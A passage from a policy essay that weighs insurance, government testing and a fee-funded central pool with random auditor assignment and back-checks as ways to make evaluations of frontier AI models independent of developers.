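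Competition could also push premiums too low, since developers would prefer an insurer that thought they were safe. If the risk of a claim were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years passing without one. An insurance manager who underpriced that risk could win business and collect bonuses for those ten years before the mistake became obvious. One flaw in a widely used model might also produce claims from many customers at once, much as falling house prices exposed many bad ratings.

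Insurers would still need someone to assess how dangerous a model is. A Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that they currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. Compulsory insurance might create demand for better evaluations, but for now insurers would probably have to charge high premiums or exclude the worst cases, which matter most here.

### Testing by governments

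A government tester doesn't need a developer's fee or repeat business, but the American and British institutes need the developer's permission for access. EU law is stronger because the European Commission can demand access to evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help. A draft of the detailed rules would let it demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure it runs on, at every level available to the developer's own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supports this because testers can't find every systemic risk by sending a model questions from outside.

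The largest drawback is a shortage of expertise. Fortune notes that most specialists in the safety of advanced AI work for the companies building it, and governments would struggle to match their pay. Tests that take months could also delay a useful model, or a fix for a dangerous one.

Government testers can face political pressure too, as American audit inspectors have. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that private evaluators should do the testing under government supervision, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

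### A central pool

The Federation proposes a neutral federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from developers, accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would not choose their own auditors, so auditors would have no reason to please them to get more work. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to the reform that worked in Gujarat.

A common fund is less useful if the developers control it. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would start. Pooling the money would give evaluators a steadier income than charitable donations and weaken their tie to any one company. But an evaluator who upset several developers, for example by criticising a practice they shared, could still worry about the next grant, so an outside board should decide who gets the money.

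To match that reform, the pool would also need random assignment and back-checks. For the back-checks, a second team could secretly repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. If an evaluator had softened ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the second team would recheck at least one of them. Judgements about catastrophic risk are harder to repeat because no correct answer is available. For those, the pool could occasionally give evaluators a model with a planted flaw and check whether they reported it.

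These checks would take up more of the scarce experts' time. Random assignment also needs enough experts in each speciality, since a biologist can't replace a specialist in deceptive models. If only two teams were qualified, a developer would have an even chance of guessing which one it would get. The back-checkers would probably know the people they were checking. Training new teams would help, but they would need access to advanced models to learn on.

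Developers may object to admitting strangers they can't screen. The pool could let them reject a team for a specific security reason if someone outside the company agreed that the reason was good enough. A more serious weakness is that the Federation describes its fee as opt-in, so a developer that expected a harsh report could stay out. Illinois already requires an audit every year, so its legislature could close this gap by making developers accept whichever auditor a pool assigned.
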